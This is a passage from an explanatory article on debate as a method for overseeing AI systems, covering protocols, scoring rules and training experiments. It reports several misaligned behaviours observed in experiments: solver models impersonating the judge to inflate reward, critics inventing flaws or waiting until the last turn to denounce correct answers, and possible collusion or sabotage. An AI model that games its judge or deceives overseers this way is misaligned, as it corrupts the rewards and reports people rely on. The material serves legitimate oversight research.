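But Bob can make the same complaint about a sound argument. Suppose Alice has a true claim that rests on 100 true steps, all of them necessary. Bob pretends that the claim is false, gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being true, and says that exactly one is false. Alice knows that every step is true, but whichever one she picks, Bob's probability is only one percentage point too low, even though he is entirely wrong about the claim.

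The protocol deals with this by raising the stakes every round, so that Bob loses more from a small error later than he gained from a large error earlier. How fast the stakes need to rise depends on how fragile the argument is. An argument is *ρ-stable* (pronounced "rho-stable") if, when every sub-claim has only a small chance of being wrong, the conclusion is at most ρ times as likely to be wrong as the least certain sub-claim. For Alice's 100 steps, ρ is 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can add up to certain error in the conclusion.

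If Alice knows the answers to all her sub-claims and her argument is stable enough, she can guarantee herself an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. If she often answers wrongly, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below that and needs only moderately more computation than hers. She therefore does best to answer correctly. With three rounds, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 of the final stake when ρ is 4, but only one hundred-millionth when ρ is 100. Developers would have to run a huge number of debates before such a small advantage affected what Alice learned.

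An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined as co-authors.

If all of Alice's arguments are unstable, the protocol will reject her true claims along with her false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish unstable arguments for true claims from those for false ones. The protocol therefore avoids obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting the sound arguments that resemble them. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing the protocol, Barnes called the technical work impressive but said that it didn't solve her original examples. She had always seen the problem as distinguishing certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol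 still excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate.

The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy but not how to find it, because it constructs the strategy from the correct answers, which nobody has. The researchers hope that training would find one. Bob's strategy is also tailored to Alice's. It keeps her payment low only on average across many questions, so she might still get away with a wrong answer to a particular one. The upper limit on Bob's work is proportional to 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and has 90 digits for 99.

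Bob also has to know what Alice knows. In the same discussion, a reader asked what happens if she knows where the flaw is and he doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two models are similar, and that a stronger Alice might make arguments Bob can't defend against. The protocol therefore depends on the debaters being equally skilled, though equal skill isn't enough to prevent obfuscated arguments.

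### Objecting to fragile support

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that works for the same kinds of arguments. Their example is a claim that is true if most published papers on a question are correct and support the claim.

Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that two thirds of them, 66, are correct and support her. If the majority is against her, at most 49 papers meet that description, so at least 17 of the 66 on her list don't belong there. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, a paper he picks from her list at random has at least a one in four chance of being one of them. Ten such picks would expose her about 94 per cent of the time.

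But if Alice claims only 50 of the 99 papers, a single error would overturn her majority. Checking one paper at random would find it only one time in 50, and Bob would have to check the entire list to be sure of finding it. The protocol therefore lets him object that her support is too fragile, and she loses if he is right.

In full, the protocol works as follows:

1. Before the debate, everyone agrees how the answers to sub-claims will determine the answer to a claim (here, by majority vote) and how much fragility to allow.
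2. Alice states her answer, breaks the claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If her answers don't add up to her conclusion, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how fragile the argument is. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with a higher chance of picking the ones that matter more. Alice must now defend her answer to that sub-claim in the same way.
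5. After an agreed number of levels, the judge checks the last sub-claim. Alice wins if she answered it correctly.

The measure of fragility is *fractional block sensitivity*, a concept from the study of how many queries an algorithm needs. Imagine a saboteur who wants to overturn Alice's conclusion by making some of her answers wrong. He can choose which ones at random, as long as the conclusion always changes. He keeps the highest chance of any one answer being wrong as low as he can, so that random checks are likely to miss the errors. The sensitivity is 1 divided by that chance, so a chance of 1 in 4 gives a sensitivity of 4, and 1 in 50 gives 50. The sensitivity equals ρ in the definition of stability.

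For a majority vote of 99 papers, it equals the number of papers Alice claims, divided by the number of errors that would overturn her majority:

| Papers Alice claims | Errors needed to overturn her majority | Sensitivity | Lowest chance that one pick finds an error, if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

If an argument has several levels, Bob has to pick a false sub-claim at each one, so his overall chance of success is the product of his chances at each level. With d levels, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, he exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Running the debate about 3ρ^d times raises this to around 95 per cent. Checking every statement at the bottom of the argument would take q^d checks, where q is again the number of sub-claims per claim. The table compares the number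 of debates with the number of checks when each claim rests on 99 sub-claims and has a sensitivity of 4.

| Levels | ρ^d | q^d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99 |
| 3 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 9.5 billion |

When every sub-claim must be true, ρ equals q and the protocol saves nothing. Ruth's total for the house repairs is correct only if both of her half-totals are, so ρ and q are both 2. After ten halvings, ρ^d is 1,024, the number of receipts.

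The new protocol has two theoretical advantages over prover-estimator debate. First, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the opponent does. Bob no longer needs to tailor his strategy to Alice's, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Second, the guarantee applies to each individual question. If Alice answers one wrongly, Bob can expose her on that question by running enough debates, however rarely she is wrong elsewhere.

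Bob's job is also easier than in the receipts example, because he only needs to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her sub-claims, not which of them are true. But the protocol can reject true claims. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are correct and support Alice, she is right but still loses unless everyone agreed to allow a sensitivity of 50.

### Why nobody can do much better without looking inside the judge

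Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol of this kind can need many fewer checks. They imagine a checker who can see the whole argument, has an honest Bob to help, and can ask m questions about the statements at the bottom. If each of the d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any way of choosing the questions, there is some set of errors that overturns the conclusion but that the checker will find with probability at most m/ρ^d. To be right 90 per cent of the time whether or not those errors are there, she has to ask at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions, which is about 820 for five levels and a sensitivity of 4. This total includes both Bob's questions and the judge's, so the judge might ask very few herself.

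This lower limit applies only if human judgement is a *black box*, meaning that the checker can see a person's answers to its questions but not how the person reaches them. A proof *relativises* if it still works when everyone involved can consult the same black box, whatever is inside it. There is a good argument that proofs about debate should relativise. The judgements that a debate ultimately depends on come from people, and nobody can write a person's judgement as a program.

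Some of the most powerful theorems in complexity theory are false when the calculation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out. One example is Adi Shamir's proof that a single untrusted party, with no opponent, can convince a weak checker of any true claim in PSPACE. The method turns the claim into a polynomial, with 1 for true, 0 for false and multiplication for "and". The checker can then test the polynomial at values that are neither true nor false, such as 17. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a random test will usually expose a lie. But if one step depends on a person's opinion of a study, the checker would have to ask what that person would think if "the study was randomised" had a truth value of 17, and that question has no meaningful answer.

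A debate between two opponents doesn't need the polynomials, because the debaters argue until they reach a question that a person can answer, and then ask her. The 2018 result about PSPACE therefore holds whatever is in the black box. A theory of human oversight must meet at least this requirement, but meeting it doesn't help if the debaters can't find their best moves or the judge is mistaken.

Debate also needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and develop methods that use a single model. According to Li and colleagues, these methods work for calculations that use human judgements if the conclusion survives errors in a small share of the answers, or if the black box has a simple algebraic structure. People's opinions probably have no such structure. A calculation whose conclusion survives errors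 in any 10 per cent of the answers has a sensitivity of at most 10, so random checks also work well for calculations that meet the first condition, and an opponent may add little.

### Which questions have stable support

Conclusions that draw on many separate pieces of evidence are often stable. If two thirds of the trials of a drug show that it works, then up to a sixth of all the trials could be worthless without changing the majority. Or suppose Joan has six separate signs that the tank is leaking, and any four would convince her father. Three of them would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion, so its sensitivity is only 2.

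But Joan might instead argue in six steps, each of which has to be true: the tank leaks, the water runs along a joist, the joist passes over the bedroom, and so on. Then the sensitivity is 6, and it rises with every step she adds. The claim that all 100 tiles on a roof are sound has a sensitivity of 100. Many safety claims have the same form, such as the claim that no line of a program does anything harmful. Contracts can be fragile too, and a single misplaced comma once cost the United States government $38.4 million.

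One false step can invalidate a long mathematical proof, but a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence. It is an open question whether real arguments divide neatly this way.

A claim that has stable support overall may also rest on evidence that is individually fragile. If 66 of 99 papers support Alice, a few mistaken papers won't matter. But any one paper may be correct only if all 100 steps in its analysis are right. If a quarter of the papers are false, and each false paper has one faulty step, Bob will need about 400 tries to find a single mistake. This is much less work than checking all 9,900 steps, but still a lot for one claim.

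The papers might also share a weakness. In their post, which uses the earlier definition of stability, Brown-Cohen and Irving say a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They add that somebody then needs a reason to believe the evidence is independent, and ask whether a judge who sees three pieces could tell. If all 66 papers rely on one survey, each depends on that survey being sound, and the argument that it is sound may be fragile.

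Barnes still sees some hope for long, fragile arguments. Mathematicians who know a field well can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so if a proof contained a mistake, they would have a good idea where to look. A protocol that could detect when debaters have this ability could allow them much longer arguments, but nobody has designed one yet. Barnes also thinks that her recipe for obfuscated arguments may work less often than she feared, or that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

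Some knowledge may not consist of reasoning steps. Barnes and Christiano distinguish what people and machines work out by reasoning from what they learn by finding patterns in data, and think debate is mainly suited to checking the first. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the related argument that AI systems' advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from learning facts that people haven't learned. For example, a model might learn to translate a language from a huge amount of text without seeing any translations. It might then translate a sentence correctly but have no short argument for its translation that a judge who doesn't know the language could check.

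## Whether rewards for winning make arguers truthful

The protocols for narrowing a dispute need at least one honest arguer. The protocol Joan followed assumed that she would be willing to say which half of Ruth's total was wrong. People may be honest out of conscience or because they care about their reputations, but developers who train AI systems to debate can't rely on either. Training makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward, and in a debate the reward goes to whichever system persuades the judge. The developers hope that the truth persuades the judge often enough for the systems to learn to tell it.

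### Debaters who have to defend a falsehood

Suppose both sisters have been in the attic and seen water running from the tank. Their father wants to hear a proper argument, so he tells Ruth to argue for the roof and Joan to argue for the tank. The sisters get equal time, know the same facts and gain the same amount by winning. But Ruth can win only by saying something she knows is false. If neither had been in the attic, each might have believed the side their father gave her.

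When a zero-sum debate assigns the sides and both debaters know the answer, one of them has to argue for a claim it knows is false. Two copies of one AI system know the same things, so a system that plays both sides equally often will do this in half of the debates where it knows the answer.

This may not matter if the judge still reaches the right verdict. In the 2018 game with handwritten digits, the player who had to lie usually lost. But according to OpenAI, it was particularly easy to pass off a digit as an 8 or a 9, for example by claiming that a 5 was an 8.

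If debaters can choose their sides, rewarding them for winning may teach them to pick the true one. Suppose a debater who tells the truth beats one who doesn't 70 per cent of the time, and two debaters with the same answer each win half the time. The table gives a debater's chance of winning.

| | Opponent defends the truth | Opponent defends the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| **Defend the truth** | 50% | 70% |
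| **Defend the falsehood** | 30% | 50% |

Letting debaters choose which answer to defend makes them truthful only on questions where the truth has an advantage with the particular judge. On those questions, the truth is the better choice whatever the opponent does, so both debaters should learn to give it. But if a falsehood beats the truth 55 per cent of the time, both should learn to give the false answer, and the judge will hear no objection to it.

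Two debaters who give the same answer also have little to argue about. Recent training experiments mostly avoid this by having one system choose an answer and another criticise it. The proposer can then tell the truth, but the critic has to attack right answers as well as wrong ones unless the rules let it concede and make conceding worthwhile.

### A scheme that rewards concession

Abram Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, proposed a scoring rule meant to make arguers truthful. He starts from a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, that if an option is terrible by a person's own values, there is always a way to explain why to that person. Demski calls such an explanation a *defeater*. A judge who heard only genuine defeaters could avoid the worst options, but a clever system could also invent fake defeaters. Demski therefore assumes that every bad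 argument, including a fake defeater, has a genuine defeater of its own. He finds it hard to say what would make an argument bad if nobody could ever explain what was wrong with it.

In his game, one debater makes a proposal and the two then take turns. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement, if left unanswered, would defeat the previous one. If it would, the speaker gains one point and the opponent loses two. A speaker who concedes or fails to convince the judge scores nothing. Points accumulate across turns, and the debate may stop at random after any turn.

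In Demski's example, somebody has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it.

| Statement | Debater 1 | Debater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debater 1: Buy a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| Debater 2: Your next flat might not allow pets, so take doughnuts to work instead | −2 | +1 |
| Debater 1: A friend would take the kitten, and your colleagues would hardly touch the doughnuts | +1 | −2 |
| Debater 2 concedes | 0 | 0 |
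| **Total** | **−1** | **−1** |

Debater 2 would have scored 0 by conceding immediately. More generally, suppose the judge is sure to accept an attack at first, and let p be the chance that the opponent then refutes it. Ignoring any later turns:

average score from attacking = 1 − 2p

So a debater should attack only if the chance of a refutation, p, is below one half. If a refutation took away only one point, as in a zero-sum version of the game, the average gain from attacking would be 1 − p, which is never negative.

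| Chance that the opponent refutes the attack | Average score with +1 and −2 | Average score with +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| 30% | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.5 |
| 90% | −0.8 | +0.1 |

Under the zero-sum points, a debater who has run out of true things to say loses nothing by attacking with a false claim. At worst, the opponent takes the point back, and the debate might end before that happens. Demski's larger penalty makes giving up better than attacking. If the judge might reject the attack, it is worthwhile only if the chance that she accepts it is more than twice the chance that the opponent later refutes it.

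Demski saw another advantage in his game. Both debaters are supposed to be honest, so if developers had a tool that could detect lies inside a neural network, they could penalise every lie. In a contest that needs a liar, the same penalty would punish one debater for doing what the contest requires. But he also saw a drawback: if the first answer is good, an honest opponent concedes at once, so the systems get little practice at refuting lies.

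### Why the sides might spare each other

Earlier the same year, Vojtěch Kovařík (2020) argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that such changes could ruin a debate. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw in her opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise her chance of winning by 5 per cent, but would create a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. She will mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but will keep quiet if, to encourage clarity, the rules penalise both sides for confusing the judge.

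Kovařík argues that when the debaters' total reward can vary, each has to weigh exposing the other's flaws against keeping the total high. In Demski's game, every successful attack reduces the total by one point, so the debaters do best together if they never criticise each other. Demski accepted that this is a serious problem if every argument has a convincing false reply. In that case, his game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player can gain one point by making the other lose two.

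A zero-sum score may not be enough to keep the debaters opposed either. A commenter on Kovařík's essay imagined a judge who gives the reward by pressing a button. In training, a finger near the button and a current in the wire below it always occur together. One debater might learn the goal of getting the finger there, while the other learns the goal of preventing the current. The judge could then achieve both goals by cutting the wire before pressing the button. Kovařík replied that using copies of one system as the debaters would prevent most such cases.

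Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a different criticism of Demski's scheme in an exchange under the essay. He argued that on Demski's own assumptions, honesty is already an equilibrium in an ordinary zero-sum debate, because an honest debater can always find a genuine answer to a false attack. If arguments run out before the debate ends, she also gets the last word and wins.

Shah also pointed out that the two-point penalty can protect a liar. Suppose the first debater lies. The second could expose the lie, but there is a 60 per cent chance that the liar would then fool the judge with a false rebuttal. Exposing the lie would score 1 − (0.6 × 2) = −0.2 on average, so the second debater concedes and the lie goes unchallenged. With the zero-sum points, she would have objected. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". His scheme works only if the chance that a false rebuttal succeeds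 is below one half in every case, which he called a high bar.

Shah argued that if every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest from dishonest play. Demski suspected that such replies do exist but that the true ones are easier to find, so training might still arrive at honesty. He added a note to his essay conceding that he had given little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring.

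Shah seems to have had the stronger argument here, though zero-sum scoring also works only if true objections are easier to make convincing than false ones. And a debate can reward an answer only if somebody can defend it. Demski's example was what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If Plato had fish, then "fish" is the true answer, but no argument could establish it. Shah agreed that a debate wouldn't produce that answer, and thought the best result would be the conclusion that nobody can tell.

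### Learning what the judge will accept

These arguments are about debaters who already know how to win. A system in training has to find out what persuades the judge, and it may learn bad habits in the process. Tosca Lechner and colleagues study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, a proposer answers a series of yes-or-no questions, a responder argues against each answer, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the true answers, so they can learn only from the verdicts.

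A simple example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the father asks the same question every day. Joan proposes an answer and supports it with one of two arguments. One argument leads him to the correct verdict whatever Ruth says. If Joan uses the other, he gives whatever verdict Ruth recommends in her reply. Neither daughter knows the answer or which argument has which effect.

Now suppose Ruth always gives in. If Joan starts with the wrong answer and the weaker argument, she wins every day and has no reason to try anything else. She starts this way one time in four, so on average at least a quarter of the answers are wrong, however long the sisters continue.

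Giving in is as good as any other strategy for Ruth by a common standard, the number of debates she would lose in the worst case. In that case Joan always uses the decisive argument, so Ruth loses every debate whatever she says. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the debates that a responder lost but could have won. Ruth then has a reason to contest every answer, and Joan makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before she finds the right one. This works because each time Joan gives a wrong answer, either she loses the debate, which counts against her, or the answer survives although Ruth could have refuted it, which counts against Ruth.

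Even with this better standard, opposed debaters may fail where cooperating ones succeed. In another example, the judge's verdict on one question is always right, so anyone who remembers it can answer correctly after at most one mistake. On an endless supply of other questions, the proposer knows the answer but has to guess which of two arguments the judge will find decisive, and a good responder beats it half the time. No proposer can therefore be sure of losing fewer than half of its debates. A proposer that answers the first question at random every time also loses no more than half, so it counts as optimal. If the first question comes up 1,000 times in a row, that proposer gives about 500 wrong answers, while cooperating debaters would give at most one.

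The paper's claim that opposed debaters cannot learn in such cases seems too strong. A proposer that remembered the verdict would do equally well in the worst case and give only one wrong answer. The example does show that a system can play as well as possible against the worst-case opponent without learning anything.

Cooperation doesn't protect debaters from a judge who makes mistakes. Suppose that with a perfect judge, the best cooperating debaters would give d wrong answers before learning the truth. Lechner and colleagues construct cases where k wrong verdicts cause on the order of d × k wrong answers. Their construction has 4d possible arguments. If the true answer is yes, one of these arguments convinces the judge, and if it is no, none does. The debaters can try two arguments in each debate, so they need 2d debates to try them all. If they alternate between answering yes and no during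 those debates, they are wrong d times.

But suppose the judge wrongly says no the first k times he hears the convincing argument. The debaters then have to try every argument k + 1 times before they can be sure. With d = 10 and 20 wrong verdicts, any strategy gives at least about 200 wrong answers in the worst case. If a learner is given the answers instead of verdicts, and k of those answers are wrong, the extra mistakes are roughly k plus a term that grows more slowly, so each wrong answer it is given does much less harm than a wrong verdict.

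### Early experiments with assigned sides

The first experiments that trained language models to debate mostly assigned the debaters sides. NYU's Alignment Research Group used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each debater gave one speech for its assigned answer. The researchers made 16 debaters of different skill from models that are now very old, partly by training them on pairs of speeches to make them more likely to produce the more persuasive speech in each pair.

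In the preliminary results, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. But accuracy also rose with the skill of consultants, whom the researchers had trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. In one comparison, the judge saw two consultants' speeches side by side, and in another, the researchers averaged the judge's separate verdicts on them. The gain might therefore have come from hearing better speeches for both answers, without any rivalry between the speakers.

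The final paper was more favourable to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that a judge answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win, but found no such relationship for consultants. The result doesn't show that the debaters became truthful, since a debater with the wrong answer still had to defend it.

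### Training a system to answer under criticism

More recent experiments let the first debater choose its answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems. RLAIF is *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, in which an AI judge decides the reward. *Reward hacking* means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

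One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved a problem as "Alice" and criticised the solution as "Bob". A weaker judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The judge never changed during training. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison where they rewarded Alice for being right.

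| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading only her solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after also reading Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between relying on the judge alone and having the true answers. The gain is only about two percentage points and is based on four training runs with debate and three without. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their calculation overstates the certainty of the result, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

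The results after the peak may matter more. When the judge read only Alice's solutions, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob. These impersonations appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

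With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who don't have the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that keeps it steady could be very useful.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, debates that included a rebuttal from Alice did better than debates without one, and both did better than the judge alone. With the ordinary judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

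### What the critic learned

Bob's behaviour is less encouraging. In one version, his instructions described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions and mention only serious flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding helped Alice win and left him with little reward. He behaved just like a Bob instructed to present the strongest case against her. He often pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problems.

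The reward could also override instructions to be dishonest. When Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. She then learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. But a Bob told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors, and the judge kept believing him. The reward made Alice accurate because accuracy was her easiest way to win, while Bob could win by deceiving the judge.

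The researchers had to limit Bob's criticism to 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. In a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. A limit prevents this, but it also stops Bob from properly explaining a subtle mistake.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard it as a failure in itself if Bob, the critic, lies. They compare him to a lawyer who argues his case whether or not his client is guilty. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob matters only insofar as he improves it. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton were disappointed that he relied on capital letters and talk of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

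In preliminary experiments, debates that let Bob concede a draw for partial credit did no better than the judge alone. Rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the truth worked only slowly, even though he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that directly. He evidently had trouble persuading this judge of what he could work out. The judge's verdicts may have responded too little to his arguments, or been too noisy for him to learn from.

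Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment in which Wells and colleagues saw a more serious version of the problem. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious criticism, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a version with more turns, the critic would first agree with a solution, then denounce it in its final reply, when the solver could no longer answer.

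A solver can improve even while the judge gets worse. If the judge accepts 40 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, it rejects most right answers, but a right answer still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Training breaks down only when the judge no longer accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Wells's model could already solve most of the problems, so it had little left to learn except how to influence the judge. They think that debate training probably teaches debaters to hack the judge by default, unless developers restrict them, so the two experiments agree more than they first appear to.

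### Whether the critic needs training

Training a critic is expensive and might be unnecessary. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) tested this without training any model. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism, and had a weaker judge score the results. They then imitated training by favouring the solutions that won most often, and could do the same for criticisms and rebuttals.

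The study used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. On the programming questions, favouring solutions that the judge liked reduced accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic prevented this. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematics. Favouring the most effective criticisms made no significant difference overall, and an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as one selected for winning.

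Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, and call it essential to train the critic and the model together. In their preliminary experiments, critics that didn't learn during training did no better than no critic. The methods may explain the difference. Gould and colleagues chose the best of 10 or 20 attempts, which can find only tricks the model already uses occasionally, while long training can develop new ones that work against an unchanging critic. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its data were too noisy to detect a small benefit, and that its critics had no private space to reason, so they sometimes listed several imaginary flaws before finding a real one.

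### What a developer would have to establish

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The 2025 sketch by Buhl and colleagues imagines an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the system by debate and then has to support four claims:

1. The system has become good at the debate game.
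2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest while the company is using it.
4. The work can tolerate some errors.

A developer can't conclude that a system is good at the game just because it has stopped improving. Alice and Bob both seemed to stop improving well before training ended, but Alice was still less accurate than when the researchers rewarded true answers. In the example where Ruth always gave in, Joan won every debate with a false answer because she never tried the true one. The developer therefore also needs evidence that training explored the honest strategies.

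Models may be harder to train in more elaborate debate protocols. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, in which Bob puts probabilities on Alice's sub-claims. They point out that Buhl and colleagues recommend training a model through a debate that meets the theory's conditions but never tested one. In Guan and Hou's own test, the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou conclude that training may not be able to find an equilibrium that exists in theory.

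Their experiment is weak evidence against the protocol itself. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model that sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training. They also trained the estimator to match the verdicts of a stronger model, whereas in the original protocol Bob's reward is the opposite of Alice's.

The claim that a good debater is mostly honest is the hardest to support. It holds only if the judge's errors don't accumulate as they do in Lechner's examples and the debaters can find the flaws in the arguments. The Google DeepMind experiment measured only whether Alice's final answers were correct, and a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The same model learned to bluff when it played Bob. Kenton and colleagues leave open whether debate training reduces deception more generally, so nobody yet knows whether habits from one role carry over to other tasks.

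Buhl and colleagues would continue to train the system while it is in use, to keep it honest. This assumes that the debaters still try to beat each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned systems could collude to fool the judge, so they want to start debate training before a system has any such tendency.

The work can tolerate more errors if they are unrelated to each other. Alice was wrong about a quarter of the time at her best, and a company might cope with independent mistakes at that rate by repeating experiments. But repetition won't help if the system has learned to exploit a weakness in the judge, because it will make the same mistake every time.

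## What judges do with the arguments they hear

Developers who reward debaters for winning rely on the judge to recognise a good argument. Many researchers have therefore left the debaters untrained and measured only how often a judge reaches the right answer after hearing them. The results depend a good deal on why the judge needed help.

Ruth and Joan's father can't climb into the attic, so he lacks information. A photograph of the tank would put him in the same position as his daughters. But if the sisters disagree about whether the joists can carry a new tank, and each hires an engineer, their father can read every page of both calculations and still not know which is right. More documents won't help him then, because he lacks the ability to evaluate them.

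A debate can give a judge missing information because each side presents the facts that support its case. Making up for a judge's lack of ability is harder, because the debate has to make the reasoning easier to check, but it is closer to what AI developers will need.

### Judges who have not read the story

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long texts. The debaters know the whole text, while the judge doesn't. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate these questions for one round, and then for two. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither version made judges significantly more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled humans helped judges, but debates between copies of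 GPT-4 didn't.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got debates between language models to help judges find the right answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words and defended different answers for three rounds. For each speech, the model wrote 16 drafts, and the researchers used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not. In the comparison condition, a single adviser had to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

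| What the judge had | Language-model judge correct | Human judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

People who can read the story answer about 89 per cent of such questions correctly, and probably more of the ones chosen here, so debate gave the human judges most of what they were missing. The judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. They were at least 75 per cent confident on about two thirds of the questions, and they got 94 per cent of those right. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference, which surprised the researchers.

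Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was. In a debate, extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent. Khan and colleagues suggest that a lone adviser already argues well for right answers, so extra attempts mostly help it find deceptive arguments for wrong ones.

This set-up depended on the checked quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and a judge who hadn't read the story couldn't tell. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had picked poor quotations. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from debaters showing judges the right passage, which they hadn't seen.

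### Judges who can see everything

Two years before Google DeepMind trained Alice and Bob, Kenton and colleagues at the same company tested whether debate also helps a judge who has all the material. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Three datasets came with a text that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge saw what the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

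On every collection, judges did better after hearing a debate than after hearing a single adviser. When a text was hidden from them, judges who heard a debate also did better than judges working alone, but not better than judges who could read the text. When nothing was hidden, debate helped judges only slightly or not at all compared with working alone.

Debate's victory over a single adviser is less impressive than it sounds, because the adviser must defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every word would therefore be right only 50 per cent of the time. If the adviser could choose its own answer and was right 75 per cent of the time, the same judge would also be right 75 per cent of the time.

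Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied advisers who argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves, a setup called *open consultancy*. Judges believed these advisers just as readily when the advisers were wrong as when they were right. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges became slightly worse at accepting right answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones. That is an advantage if the verdicts will be used as rewards.

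The researchers thought that language models might be unusually bad at judging debates, because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly.

### A critic who is free to agree

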